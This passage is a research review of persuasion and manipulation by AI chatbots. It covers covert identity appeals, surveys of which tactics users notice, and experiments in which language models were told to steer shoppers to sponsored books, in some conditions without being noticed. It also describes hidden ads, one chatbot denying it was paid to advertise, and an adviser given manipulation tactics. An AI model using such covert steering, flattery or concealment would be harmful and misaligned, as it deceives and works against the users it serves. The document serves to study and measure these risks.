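Telling people how an advertisement was targeted can also backfire. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, found that people mind more when a company uses information it has inferred about them than when it uses information they have provided. Similarly, they suggest, a woman may tell a friend that she is trying to lose weight but would probably dislike hearing him guess it, even correctly. The Intercept (2018) reports that people were 17% less interested in buying when told that an advertisement relied on inferred information than when told that it relied on information they had provided, or told nothing.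 In a related test with 449 people, telling them about tracking across websites lowered interest by about 24%.

Kim, Barasz and John argue that disclosure reduces interest when it makes people think more about their privacy than about the benefits of a personalised offer. This does not fully explain why the Ohio State students responded well, since they too had learned that someone was using their browsing. The flattering label may have made up for the intrusion, or the students may have minded it less because they were in a laboratory. An experiment would have to vary the flattery and the disclosure separately to find out.

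### Group appeals in politics

Political campaigns also address people by group, and some of their messages reach people outside the target group. *When Pandering is Not Persuasive* (Hersh and Schaffner, 2011) tested such appeals in a survey of 2,500 Americans before the 2010 congressional elections. Respondents read about a fictional candidate, either a Democrat or a Republican, who promised to "work hard on behalf of" the middle class, Latinos, unions or religious conservatives. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to vote for him.

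The promise to the middle class earned ratings near 50. Promises to narrower groups mostly earned about 30, because people outside the group rated Williams lower. Group members seldom preferred a promise to their own group over one to the middle class. The clear exception was born-again Christians, who rated a Republican over 20 points higher when he promised to work for religious conservatives.

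The results for Latinos and union members are much less certain. Each group made up about 7% of the sample, or roughly 16 people per version of the message in the main analysis of 1,791 respondents. Hispanic respondents rated a Republican about 20 points higher when he appealed to Latinos, but even that gap could have been due to chance. In the published version, *Targeted Campaign Appeals and the Value of Ambiguity*, Hersh and Schaffner (2013) conclude that "mistargeted" voters penalise candidates enough to cancel the gains from targeting.

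These voters, who had not been mistaken for members of the group, had learned that Williams might put someone else first. That penalty should deter a candidate from making narrow promises on television, but it offers no protection against promises made in a private message or chat that outsiders never see.

### Do identity appeals go unnoticed?

Most of these experiments measured liking, voting or buying, so they cannot test the common claim that identity appeals work because people don't notice them. Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closest. They showed sports fans the DirecTV slogans, then asked three questions about persuasion, including how far the company was using "inappropriate, unfair, or manipulative means". The answers did not differ reliably between the explicit slogan and the gentle one, although the explicit one made people less likely to buy. Fans seem to have resisted the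 explicit slogan without finding it more manipulative.

That is weak support for the claim. With only 104 participants, the comparison could have missed a difference of about half a standard deviation. The paper does not report the average answers, so the fans may have thought both slogans manipulative, or neither. None of them saw a slogan without an identity appeal, so the study cannot show whether the gentle one raised suspicion at all.

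People notice some identity appeals. When Bic sold pastel pens "For Her", women posted Amazon reviews mocking the idea that they needed their own pens. In a pilot study for the soap and television experiments, 64 students could tell identity-defining slogans from identity-referencing ones in all eight pairs they saw, but they had just read definitions of both.

People often don't object when an ad lightly refers to their identity, but they can feel pressured when it explicitly defines that identity. Those who accept a light reference may still have noticed it.

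### Predictions for an assistant that infers identity

An AI assistant can use someone's identity without mentioning it. Suppose a woman mentions her toddler while asking for help with meal planning. When she later asks about cars, the assistant starts with child seats and luggage space, then recommends a car that its operator earns money from, all without saying "as a parent". Researchers could compare this assistant with three others that recommend the same car. One would give general reasons, another would call it a good car for parents, and the third would say that any responsible parent would choose it.

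The unstated appeal should persuade more parents than the general reasons, without making them feel more pressure, because it makes no claim about parents that they could object to. It should not make them see themselves as more devoted parents, because labels in the advertising experiments worked only on people who recognised the inference. A change in self-image among users who noticed nothing would be evidence against this explanation. Conversation complicates the test because users know the assistant has read what they typed, and some may work out why child seats came first.

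The line about responsible parents should put off confident parents and persuade unsure ones. Advertisers usually cannot tell which parents are unsure, but an assistant often could, because worried parents tend to say so. If it used the line only with unsure parents, it might avoid most of the backlash. None of this covers an assistant that claims to be a parent itself, as chatbots with invented identities did on Reddit.

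Researchers would need to ask users what they noticed before revealing anything. They would also need to ask users who got only general reasons, to count false alarms. They could then have the assistant tell a user that it chose the car because it guessed she has children. Her interest should fall if she had only hinted at them, and fall less or not at all if she had mentioned them outright. It should fall further if the guess was about her race or sex and relied on a stereotype. An unstated wrong guess should do little harm, because a user without children would just find the advice about child seats irrelevant.

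## Interviews and surveys: what people pick out when shown examples

Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, interviewed 34 people about eleven short chatbot conversations. Participants read two versions of the chatbot's replies in each conversation, one with a manipulative tactic and one without. The researchers counted a tactic as recognised if the participant found the version containing it manipulative and could explain why.

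The study's eleven tactics come from earlier research and from 482 reported incidents involving chatbots. Its definition includes tactics that nobody designed, such as flattery that a model learns because people rate flattering answers highly during training. None of the eleven is a guilt trip, a deadline or a refusal to take no for an answer, so the study cannot show whether people spot overt pressure more easily than flattery.

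### Recognition by tactic

| Tactic | What participants read | Recognised by (of 34) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated intimacy | A chatbot playing a Disney princess turns sexual with a 14-year-old | 31 (91%) |
| Brand favouritism | Advice about sleeping better includes particular Amazon products | 31 (91%) |
| Simulated authority | A chatbot poses as a licensed mental health counsellor | 29 (85%) |
| Interaction padding | A chatbot gives a long-winded answer about a simple coding bug | 19 (56%) |
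| Excessive flattery | Asked for an honest guess at the user's IQ, a chatbot says 130–140 and praises their mind | 17 (50%) |
| Opaque training data | A chatbot gives a detailed summary of an article behind a paywall | 15 (44%) |

The other five tactics were agreeing with whatever the user says, slanting a political answer, abruptly asking intimate questions, building a profile of the user from earlier chats, and hiding weak reasoning behind a confident answer. If Shi and colleagues' average is right, about 23 of the 34 participants recognised each of these.

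That average is about 7.5 of 11 tactics per person, with individuals ranging from 2 to all 11. It is inconsistent with the overall rate in the same paper, 310 of 374 comparisons (82.9%), which would mean 9.1 tactics per person. An average of 7.5 would give about 255 comparisons, or 68%.

The counts in the table, which add up to 142, support the lower figure. Even if 31 people had recognised each of the other five tactics, as many as recognised the two most obvious ones, the total would be only 297. An average of 7.5 leaves about 113 for those five, hence the estimate of 23 each. People therefore probably recognised about two-thirds of the tactics.

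The ranking of tactics is also less general than it looks, because each tactic appeared in only one scenario. Anyone would object to a chatbot that makes sexual advances to a child, whether or not they had thought about manipulation. A companion app that slowly becomes affectionate with a lonely adult uses the same tactic, but people might miss it far more often. The paywalled article hides where the information came from but doesn't obviously push the reader towards anything, so some of the 19 people who did not flag it may have disagreed with the researchers' label rather than missed the tactic.

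### What made people suspicious

Participants tended to notice a tactic when the chatbot did something they thought an assistant shouldn't do, such as claiming to be a licensed counsellor, asking uninvited personal questions, or bringing up details about the user from earlier conversations. They were also suspicious when they could see who stood to gain, as with the unrequested Amazon products or an election answer that seemed to favour one side.

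Participants sometimes reacted more to how much a tactic inconvenienced them than to the tactic itself. One participant called the padded coding answer "pointless" and a waste of her time. Others found the information they needed in the same answer and later said that everything was fine.

Past experience with AI assistants also helped. One woman recognised the invented academic references at once because ChatGPT had often given her links that didn't match their content. Another participant distrusted the sleep advice after seeing an assistant add random Amazon links to its answers. Friestad and Wright's theory of persuasion knowledge would predict this, since people learn a tactic by meeting it and can then recognise it elsewhere. The theory also suggests that the first users to meet a new tactic will be poor at spotting it.

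People who felt uncomfortable did not always recognize manipulation. One man said that the chatbot's personal question "crossed a line" and made him uncomfortable, but he did not call it manipulative. Researchers who asked only how people felt would have counted him among those who noticed.

### Flattery and agreement taken for politeness

Participants expected a chatbot to be agreeable, so flattery and agreement did little to make them suspicious. In the scenario about agreement, a user has stopped taking medication and the chatbot praises them in enthusiastic, spiritual language. One participant found this heart-warming and took it for real kindness. Several others also accepted the praise as natural, although it could encourage someone to go without treatment they need.

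Flattery is particularly hard to judge when the question has no checkable answer. A user can look up whether a cited article exists, but not whether they were right to end a friendship. Cheng (2025) makes this point about social sycophancy, in which a model tells people what they want to hear about themselves. This can take the form of disagreement. If a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies that they did what was right for them, it both contradicts and flatters them. A user who watches only for agreement would miss this.

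Shi and colleagues infer from what participants told them that some missed tactics because they were concentrating on the task. As long as the reply contained the answer, these participants paid little attention to how the chatbot delivered it. The busy customers in Campbell and Kirmani's research similarly missed the motive behind a compliment, but Shi and colleagues did not vary how busy their participants were.

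Others trusted the chatbot more than their own judgment. A participant who rated her understanding of AI at 1 out of 5 said she would assume the chatbot was right to place her in the top 1–2% for intelligence. Another, who rated hers at 2, took a potentially biased suggestion as objective fact.

Across the whole group, self-rated understanding of AI had no clear or consistent link with recognition, although these two cases might suggest that people who know more about AI are harder to manipulate. Someone could understand very well how a language model works and still enjoy its compliments. But the evidence against a link is weak, because with 34 people a correlation has to reach about 0.34 to be statistically significant, and because participants estimated their own understanding.

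People may also miss a tactic because they can't see who would be behind it. Some participants put odd behaviour down to how chatbots work, or said they weren't sure it was intentional. When Shi and colleagues asked who was responsible for the fake counsellor, 22 people named the company and 8 the model. For the invented references, 11 named the company and 13 the model. A user who thinks flattery is a quirk of the software has no reason to suspect a motive behind it, as they would with a salesperson's compliment.

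### The effect of being asked to look

The participants had more help than an ordinary user gets. The recruitment advertisement didn't mention manipulation, but the consent process warned them about manipulative chatbot behaviour, and the interviewers then asked about it directly. They also had a neutral version for comparison. The woman who had found the praise for stopping medication heart-warming changed her mind when she read the more responsible reply. She wondered, "what if what I'm doing is wrong?" and then felt deceived. Another participant said she wouldn't have realised the flattery was manipulation if nobody had pointed it out.

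In everyday use people don't see the second reply, so they probably recognise these tactics less often than the interviews suggest. The 91% figure for brand favouritism is an especially poor guide to whether shoppers would notice a promoted product in a live chat. The participants were also unusual in that all were between 18 and 29 and had used a chatbot at least five times in the past month, and many were studying computing or design.

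The study may have made the tactics harder to recognize. Some participants knew little about American elections or programming and struggled to judge the replies on those topics, whereas people usually know something about the problems they bring to an assistant. The examples were also short. Someone who uses the same assistant for months might notice that it praises every idea they have, or might get so used to the praise that they stop noticing it. The interviews don't show which is more likely.

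Shi and colleagues do not report how often participants called the neutral replies manipulative, so their results don't show how well participants could tell the two kinds of reply apart. With a hit rate of 68%, d′ would be about 1.75 if the false-alarm rate were 10%, which would indicate good discrimination, but only 0.47 if it were 50%. Requiring participants to explain what felt manipulative should have prevented some random flagging, but a person who already distrusts chatbots can find a reason to object to almost any reply.

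### Recognised and liked anyway

Some participants recognised a tactic and still preferred the manipulative version. Shi and colleagues count 57 such cases out of 310 recognised tactics, or 18%. If the true number of recognised tactics was closer to 255, the share would be 22%.

The share varied widely between tactics. Only 1 of 31 people preferred the reply with the Amazon products, compared with 7 of 27 for the slanted political answer, 8 of 29 for profiling, 8 of 25 for flattery and 10 of 19 for the paywalled article. The totals for flattery and the article are doubtful, because the earlier counts show only 17 people recognising the flattery and 15 the problem with the article. Even so, the two tactics that people missed most often were also the two whose replies they most often preferred when they did notice the tactic.

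People sometimes preferred a manipulative reply for what it gave them rather than for the manipulation. In the IQ scenario, the neutral reply explained that a chatbot cannot estimate IQ from a conversation, while the flattering one gave a number. One woman who preferred the flattering reply said she didn't entirely believe it but wanted an exact figure. A cleaner test would have compared the flattering estimate with a neutral one. In the paywalled article scenario, the reader got something useful for free at the publisher's expense. One man said he preferred this even though he admitted it might be bad for society.

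Other participants saw flattery as good manners. One said the chatbot was manipulating people, "just not in a bad way". He had recognised the tactic and decided to put up with it, so a label saying the reply contained flattery would probably have made little difference.

Most participants who recognised a tactic objected to it. Some said they would protect themselves by checking the facts elsewhere or telling the assistant they had no interest in buying anything. Others thought a user could do little except stop using the product. The situations were imagined, and no participant was actually deciding whether to give up medication or buy a lamp, so the interviews cannot show whether those who recognised a tactic would have resisted it, or whether it would have worked on those who missed it.

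### Ratings of 40 ways to influence someone

Guilt, threats and persistence do appear in the survey by Muir and colleagues, which was about people rather than chatbots. The researchers identified 42 techniques from 34 publications about persuasion in settings from negotiations to online grooming. They grouped the techniques under seven strategies: building rapport, negotiating, appealing to emotion, appealing to logic, appealing to authority, citing what other people do, and applying pressure. They dropped two techniques that some people in a pilot study didn't understand, leaving 40 for the survey.

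The researchers then ran a cluster analysis, which groups similar ratings together, using three scores for each technique: how harmful it seemed, how hidden the speaker's intentions were, and where it fell on a scale from persuasion through manipulation to coercion. The ratings formed two groups, one persuasive and one manipulative-coercive. Participants saw techniques in the manipulative-coercive group as more harmful, with an average harm rating of 4.89 out of 7 compared with 2.22 for the persuasive group, but they rated the speaker's intentions as less hidden (2.53 compared with 4.12).

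The contrast between the groups exaggerates the link between harm and obviousness, because the researchers used both scores to form the groups. The direct correlation between harm and hidden intentions was only −.26. The instructions may also have affected the ratings. They told people to think of someone who wanted their money, their unpaid work or their help in stealing from an employer, and a threat made for such a purpose is easy to recognize.

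Eighteen techniques fell mainly into the persuasive group, including logical reasons, humour and compliments. Twelve fell mainly into the manipulative-coercive group, including guilt, persistence and threats. The remaining ten were ambiguous because people were too evenly split on them. Promising a reward, for example, received 85 persuasive ratings and 68 manipulative-coercive ones.

Of the 40 techniques, people rated being friendly and helpful highest for hidden intentions, lowest for harm, and highest for likelihood of working on them (4.23 out of 7). For likelihood of working, they rated threats 2.70 and victim blaming 1.85. People also saw compliments as hidden and harmless, but expected them to work only moderately well (3.08), slightly less than guilt (3.16).

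These are people's predictions about themselves. Muir and colleagues cite an earlier meta-analysis in which the perceived and actual effectiveness of messages correlated at .42, so perceived effectiveness accounts for about 18% of the variation in actual effectiveness. Predictions may be especially poor for a technique that people don't expect to notice.

The survey and the interviews produced similar results for flattery. In the survey, 125 of the 157 ratings of compliments fell into the persuasive group, and half of Shi and colleagues' participants saw nothing manipulative in an extravagant guess at their IQ. An assistant that is friendly, helpful and full of praise therefore combines techniques that people consider harmless with ones whose purpose they find hard to see. Most friendly and helpful assistants are not manipulating anyone, so treating friendliness as a warning sign would produce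 many false alarms.

### Where group appeals fall

People rated appeals to a group very differently depending on how much pressure the appeals involved.

| Technique | Hidden intentions (1–7) | Harm (1–7) | Persuasive ratings | Manipulative-coercive ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pointing out similarities with the listener | 4.35 | 2.76 | 115 | 42 |
| Treating the listener as if they already behave in the desired way | 4.10 | 3.42 | 81 | 66 |
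| Referring to social norms | 3.75 | 3.24 | 95 | 58 |
| Referring to a group's opinions | 3.51 | 3.16 | 92 | 64 |
| Applying peer pressure | 2.66 | 4.60 | 27 | 127 |

A speaker who says "I'm a parent too" seems mostly harmless, and their intentions seem fairly hard to read. A speaker who says that everyone else in the group has agreed, so the listener should too, seems harmful, with obvious intentions. The three techniques between these two are ambiguous. One of them, treating someone as if they already behave in the desired way, resembles the opening example, in which an assistant credits a mother with knowing that children need a routine.

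This ordering resembles the difference between mentioning an identity and defining it. In Bhattacharjee and colleagues' study, sports fans tolerated a slogan that mentioned them but resisted one that told them what a sports fan had to buy. But Muir and colleagues gave people general descriptions that named no group, so nobody rated an appeal to an identity they cared about. Someone who calls peer pressure harmful in a survey may not recognise it when it comes from a group they are proud to belong to.

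### Reactance and suspicion

In Muir and colleagues' study, the raters most prone to reactance saw slightly more harm in every type of technique than the least prone did. The researchers had expected them to find the techniques more obvious and less effective. Instead, these raters thought the speaker's intentions would be harder to detect and the techniques more likely to work on them, which does not suggest that they are better at noticing manipulation.

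All the differences were small, each explaining at most 1% of the variation in the ratings. The researchers also appear to have treated the more than 1,400 ratings from the 37 people in this comparison as independent, which makes differences look more certain than they are. The result for harm (p = .04) might well disappear if they accounted for each person giving up to 40 ratings.

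## Shopping experiments with hidden sponsorship

Nearly all the people Shi and colleagues interviewed recognised brand favouritism, but they had more help than a shopper in a live chat gets. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) measured how often shoppers notice a chatbot promoting a sponsor's products, and how often they choose those products.

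### Choosing a book

The researchers recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles, to receive after the study. Software randomly selected a fifth of the books people saw to be "sponsored". Sponsored books were therefore no better or worse on average than the others, and someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

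Some participants used an ordinary search page. The others chatted with an assistant that ran on one of five models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, or the Chinese models Qwen3 235b and DeepSeek v3.2. Each time the assistant searched the catalogue, it got back five books, one of them sponsored. There were five conditions:

- Search placement: the sponsored books came first on each page of results.
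- Chat placement: the assistant showed the sponsored book first in a row of recommendations, but used the neutral catalogue descriptions for all five.
- Persuasion: the layout was the same, but the researchers instructed the model to steer people towards the sponsored books.
- Labelled persuasion: the model had the same aim, but a warning told participants that the chatbot would promote some products, and those products carried a "Sponsored" label.
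- Concealed persuasion: the researchers told the model to persuade people subtly, so that they wouldn't notice.

The model had a hidden aim in both the persuasion and the concealed conditions, since nobody told the participants about the sponsors. Only the concealed condition included instructions for the model to hide what it was doing.

| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Detection accuracy |
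|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Persuasion | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Labelled persuasion | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chat made little difference to how often people chose sponsored products. The gap of 4.4 percentage points between the two placement conditions could easily be due to chance. Sponsored choices rose sharply only when the model had instructions to persuade, so people do not seem to choose a sponsored product just because a chatbot lists it first.

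Salvi and colleagues found no reliable differences between the five models. But each condition had only about 80 people per model, so the experiment could easily have missed a 15-point gap between two models.

### How many people noticed

After choosing a book, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering. Those who said yes then named the products they thought the system had favoured. Their detection score was the share of the products they named that were sponsored. Anyone who reported no bias scored zero.

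In the persuasion condition, 22.3% of participants reported bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored. Multiplying these two figures gives the overall score of 17.9%. Multiplying the corresponding figures gives the other scores too, apart from small differences because the researchers averaged across models.

| Condition | Reported any bias | Average accuracy of those who did |
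|---|---|---|
| Search placement | 11.7% | 24.4% |
| Chat placement | 10.7% | 37.6% |
| Persuasion | 22.3% | 80.1% |
| Labelled persuasion | 39.9% | 87.3% |
| Concealed persuasion | 14.6% | 68.0% |

The main failure was therefore that people didn't notice the steering. More than three-quarters of the persuasion group suspected nothing, even when a survey question raised the possibility. People who did suspect the chatbot of steering them could usually tell where.

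The placement conditions also roughly indicate how often people report bias they haven't detected. About one in nine people reported bias on the search page, but they identified sponsored books barely better than chance. Some of them may simply distrust online shops.

Every group saw a shop with some promotion, so the study has no true false-alarm rate. If we use the chat-placement figure of 10.7% instead, d′ is about 0.48 for persuasion and 0.19 for concealed persuasion. Ben, the more discerning reader in the earlier example, had a d′ of 1.39.

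The labelled group's answers are the hardest to interpret. Everyone in it had been warned that the chatbot would promote certain products, yet 60% reported no bias or steering. Some may have overlooked the labels, while others may have seen them and decided that open promotion didn't count as bias. The 35.1% is probably a better measure of how many people felt steered than of how many knew which books had sponsors.

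### Swayed without noticing

The group totals give a minimum for how many people the chatbot swayed without their noticing. Persuasion raised sponsored choices by 34.4 percentage points compared with chat placement, so it must have changed the choice of at least 34.4% of participants, but only 22.3% reported bias. Even if everyone who reported bias was swayed, at least about 12% of participants were swayed and didn't report it.

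The true figure is probably higher, because some people who noticed the steering presumably ignored it. The same calculation is inconclusive for concealed persuasion, which raised sponsored choices by 13.8 percentage points over chat placement while 14.6% of people reported bias. Everyone it swayed could have been among those who reported bias, though that is unlikely.

People also rated their overall experience the same, 4.16 out of 5, whether the chatbot persuaded them or only placed sponsored books first. A company that relied on satisfaction surveys would not have known that its assistant was steering anyone.

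### The price of concealment

Concealment made the steering harder to spot. People reported bias about as often as they did in the two placement conditions, which involved no persuasion by the model. But concealment also cut the steering's gain over chat placement by 60%, from 34.4 points to 13.8.

Here, the version that more people noticed also swayed more people. Similarly, Luguri and Strahilevitz's aggressive screens annoyed people but still got the most sign-ups. Fewer than a quarter of customers noticed the plain version, so a shop that cared only about sponsored sales would have had no reason to ask for concealment. Concealment would make sense mainly for a company that feared being found out.

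### What the models did

To find out how the models persuaded people, two of the researchers read samples of the conversations and drew up a list of eleven strategies. Six of them promote a book:

- describing it in superlatives or emotional language
- using its popularity as a reason to read it
- tying it to the reader's stated tastes
- making flattering claims that the catalogue cannot confirm
- making claims that the catalogue shows to be false
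- presenting sponsorship as a sign of quality

The other five try to make a book less appealing through caveats and warnings, descriptions that give no reason to be interested, unfavourable comparisons with another recommended book, unverifiable criticism, and false criticism.

Three newer AI models then coded all 1,207 conversations from the persuasion conditions. A strategy counted only if all three models marked it, and their results closely matched the human coders' on a test sample. The researchers compared how often each strategy appeared in descriptions of sponsored and unsponsored books.

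In the persuasion condition, the models used glowing language more often for sponsored books than for the others, by 96 percentage points. They also more often tied sponsored books to the reader's tastes (by 65 points), made flattering claims about them that couldn't be verified (43) and cited their popularity (33). Outright false claims were rare, with a gap of 3 points. The models more often added caveats about unsponsored books (by 55 points) and described them flatly (42).

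When the models had to hide their aim, they mostly used the same tactics less. The gap for personalisation fell from 65 to 33 points, and the gap for flat descriptions fell from 42 to 8. Sponsored descriptions were on average 29 words longer than the others, down from 67. The gap for caveats about unsponsored books shrank least, from 55 to 38 points.

Those caveats were also the best predictor of whether the shopper chose a sponsored book. Other things being equal, shoppers were about 21 percentage points more likely to choose one when the model attached caveats to all the unsponsored books and none of the sponsored ones than when it treated both alike. The difference was 19 points for flat descriptions and 12 for personalisation. Glowing language did not predict the choice, but the models used it so consistently that there was little variation to measure.

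A tactic like this would be easy to miss. A caveat about a slow opening chapter looks honest, and to catch the tactic a shopper would have to ask why the sponsored book never got one. Flat descriptions are even harder to spot, because the shopper would have to notice what the assistant left out.

These are correlations, because the researchers did not control which strategies a model used in each conversation. For example, a reader who complained about slow books might have prompted more caveats and also been easier to persuade. However, differences in strategy and language together accounted for over 90% of the gap between persuasion and concealed persuasion, so concealed persuasion probably worked less well because the models treated the two kinds of book more evenly.

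The experiment does not show whether shoppers would notice overt pressure more often, because none of the eleven strategies uses it. It also provides little evidence about identity appeals, since telling someone that a thriller suits their love of plot twists appeals to their tastes without claiming anything about what kind of person they are.

### The effect of a "Sponsored" label

Sponsored choices fell from 61.2% to 55.5% with the label and warning, but the difference was not statistically significant. The 95% interval runs from a fall of 15.2 points to a rise of 3.8, so the label and warning may have helped noticeably or not at all. Even a 15-point fall would have removed less than half of the increase in sponsored choices from persuasion.

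The comparison is also less reliable than the others, because the persuasion condition ran in January 2026 and the labelled and concealed conditions ran in February. The participants probably did not change much in two weeks, but random assignment does not guarantee that the groups were alike. Since the labelled group got both a warning and labels, the effect of the labels alone is unknown.

Salvi and colleagues suggest that people saw the label but didn't let it affect how they judged the chatbot's arguments. This seems plausible, because a shopper can learn from the label which book has a sponsor, but not that the caveats about the other four are part of the sales pitch. The models argued in nearly the same way with or without the label, except that they occasionally presented the sponsorship as a recommendation in itself.

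Some people may also have had no objection to the sponsorship. A sponsored thriller can still be good, and a reader who knows it is sponsored and picks it anyway has been misled only if she thinks the chatbot compared the books fairly.

### A book or a dollar

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people valued the books they had chosen by letting each participant keep the book or swap it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no reliable differences between conditions. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the choice again.

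The share of people keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in each of the three persuasion conditions, compared with 3.2 points in chat placement and a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in search placement. Most people had already taken the dollar instead of the book, so a 5-point drop means that about one in six of those in the persuasion conditions who had kept their book now swapped it for cash.

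The researchers call this reactance. They may be right, but people could also have calmly revised their opinion of a book after learning why the chatbot had praised it. The fall was just as large in the labelled group, who should have learned least from the announcement. The researchers think people learned more from the full explanation, which described the experiment as a study of manipulation, than they had from the labels.

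Salvi and colleagues also argue that the chatbot created genuine conviction, because people it had persuaded kept their books as often as anyone else. This evidence is weaker than it looks. The books cost $7.40 on average, yet about two-thirds of participants chose a dollar over their book, and in a pilot almost everyone chose two dollars. People who care so little about which book they get may be easy to persuade and still give the book up for a small sum.

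For the same reason, the 61.2% figure may not apply to a laptop or a pension, which people would think about for longer. The researchers also asked participants not to look up the books online, which removed an obvious defence. But they picked the sponsored books at random. A real advertiser could promote products that suit the customer, and might persuade more people.

### Advertisements woven into answers

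Products also come up in chats that aren't about shopping. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that worked advertisements into its answers to everyday requests. It identified the topic of a conversation, chose a matching product, profiled the user from what they had typed, and mentioned the product in its reply. Someone planning a trip to Seoul might get an itinerary that included Expedia.

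The researchers randomly assigned 179 Americans to six groups of about 30. Three groups used GPT-4o and three used the older GPT-3.5. For each model, one group saw no advertisements, one saw unlabelled advertisements, and one saw advertisements with a small "Sponsored" link below the reply. All participants believed the study was about the chatbot's personality. They did three set tasks, such as planning meals or drafting a cover letter, then one task of their own, and then chatted freely for a few minutes.

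According to the 2024 preprint of *Ads that Talk Back*, between 67% and 88% of participants in the groups shown advertisements noticed products or brands in the replies, but fewer recognised them as advertising. One participant remembered seeing Coursera and LinkedIn but assumed the chatbot had mentioned them because they were popular and trustworthy. Others mistook product links for references, which made the answers seem better sourced.

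These people noticed the product but didn't recognize why the chatbot had mentioned it. They had many chances to do so, since the chatbot mentioned products nearly eight times per conversation on average. The motive would be much harder to detect in a commercial assistant that mentioned products once a week.

People who used GPT-4o with unlabelled advertisements rated it more helpful, credible and convincing than people who used it without advertisements. Advertisements did not help GPT-3.5 in the same way, and one participant said that it "was more of a salesperson". The researchers based their claim that people preferred replies with hidden advertisements on the GPT-4o ratings, but the groups were small and each person used only one version, so nobody compared the two.

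An automated test gave the opposite result. GPT-4o graded replies to a standard set of questions and gave those with advertisements lower marks in every category. The questions were different from the participants' tasks, so the two results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that the advertisements did not improve the answers.

Labels made people warier. The group that used GPT-4o with labelled advertisements rated it lower on every measure than the group without labels, even though Tang and colleagues report that only 51.7% of people in the labelled groups noticed the link. They also report that two people clicked on it, but the preprint gives three clicks in one place and four in another, out of 58 people.

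The "Sponsored" label lowered people's opinion of the chatbot in Tang and colleagues' experiment, but had no clear effect on which book people took in Salvi and colleagues' experiment. Both findings could be true, since people can think less of an adviser and still follow the advice. Tang and colleagues measured little behaviour, and only seven of their participants clicked on a link in a reply.

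About 18 people responded to the advertisements by asking the chatbot why it kept mentioning a brand, or telling it to stop, instead of clicking on the disclosure. GPT-4o usually complied, but GPT-3.5 often failed to. One participant had to ask repeatedly for a cover letter without product links, and the final version still mentioned a website. Another person's cover letter said they used Canva, a design tool, in their teaching.

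Asking a chatbot about hidden sponsorship reveals it only if the chatbot answers honestly. One participant asked whether the chatbot was being paid to advertise and reported that it said no.

Most of the criticism came after participants reached the survey questions about advertising. Until then, many had been content with the replies. Some experienced users recognized the advertising immediately, one of them because "most LLMs do not do that". That clue will become less useful as advertising in chatbots becomes common. People may learn to expect advertising or stop paying attention to it.

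### Advertising in chatbots at the end of 2026

OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would put ads in ChatGPT. They appear on its free and low-cost tiers. *Understanding the beginning of advertising on ChatGPT* (Friedler, Lurie and Metaxa, 2026) examined who sees them there. AdExchanger's *Healthcare Ads Are Coming To ChatGPT* describes the usual format as an image, a brand name and a short message. OpenAI replaced the label "Sponsored" with "Ad" by the end of June, according to MediaPost's *ChatGPT Ads To Compete With Google Maps* (2026).

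In October, *ChatGPT is adding new ads* (Schoon, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also testing ads that appear while ChatGPT processes a request. By November, people who asked for a picture could see one under the heading "Here's an ad while we create your image", as *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads* (Search Engine Roundtable, 2026) reports. The ad disappears when the picture is ready.

OpenAI says that it marks ads visibly, keeps them separate from the images people ask for, and does not let them influence ChatGPT's answers, according to Monitorul de Galati's *ChatGPT introduce reclame în 44 de țări*, a Romanian report on the expansion to 44 countries. If so, the ads are more like the placement conditions in the book experiment than the persuasion conditions, and the 61.2% figure is a poor guide to their effect. The figure shows what could happen if a company told the assistant itself to favour a sponsor.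 Users would find it hard to tell from their own chats whether a company had done this.

The advertisements ChatGPT shows depend on the conversation. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Isn't Planning Prompt-Level Reports For ChatGPT Ads* explains that an AI model infers what the user might want to buy and writes a search query for it. If someone asks about a trip to Yosemite and later about a shoe brand, the query might be for hiking shoes, although the user never connected the two. An "About this ad" panel tells users why they saw an advertisement, but few participants in Tang and colleagues' study opened a similar explanation.

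Other companies also sell advertising around AI answers. Since 2024, Google has shown ads in AI Overviews, the summaries at the top of its search results.

One of OpenAI's newer products comes closer to a chatbot that argues for a sponsor. Businesses can build a chat agent that answers questions about their products, and Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Ads New Call-To-Actions, Business Agents Expand, More Audience Metrics & More* reports that some can promote it as a "Sponsored Business Agent". Like the chatbot in the book experiment, such an agent is labelled and can adapt its pitch to the customer. But a customer who opens a chat with a shop's own agent knows that it represents the shop, and would probably be more cautious than one who thinks she is getting neutral advice.

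## Experiments in which an adviser has a hidden aim

A chatbot that steers a reader towards the wrong novel does very little harm, but the same steering could do more in advice about money, health, politics or a quarrel with a friend. Three research teams have tested advisers with hidden aims on these subjects, using imaginary decisions or small sums of money to keep participants safe.

### How the experiments worked

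In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) studied 233 people. About half took part in Chinese and half in English. One group of 116 chose a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication and an online clothes shop. The other 117 decided how to deal with low self-esteem, a conflict with a close friend and criticism at work.

Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful purchases were a probable scam, a product that exceeded the budget immediately, and a cheap product with subscription fees that would exceed it later. The harmful ways to cope with a problem were avoiding it, venting without reflection, and blaming oneself. Participants rated all four options out of 10, talked to an assistant for about ten turns, then rated the options again.

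The assistant ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions:

- The neutral adviser had to help the user.
- The manipulative adviser had to steer the user towards one particular harmful option. Its instructions awarded 100 points for that option, 50 for another harmful one and none for the good one.
- The tactic-equipped adviser had the same aim, plus a list of eleven tactics, such as flattery, guilt trips, false urgency and drawing attention away from drawbacks.

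All three advisers had the participant's scores on a personality test.

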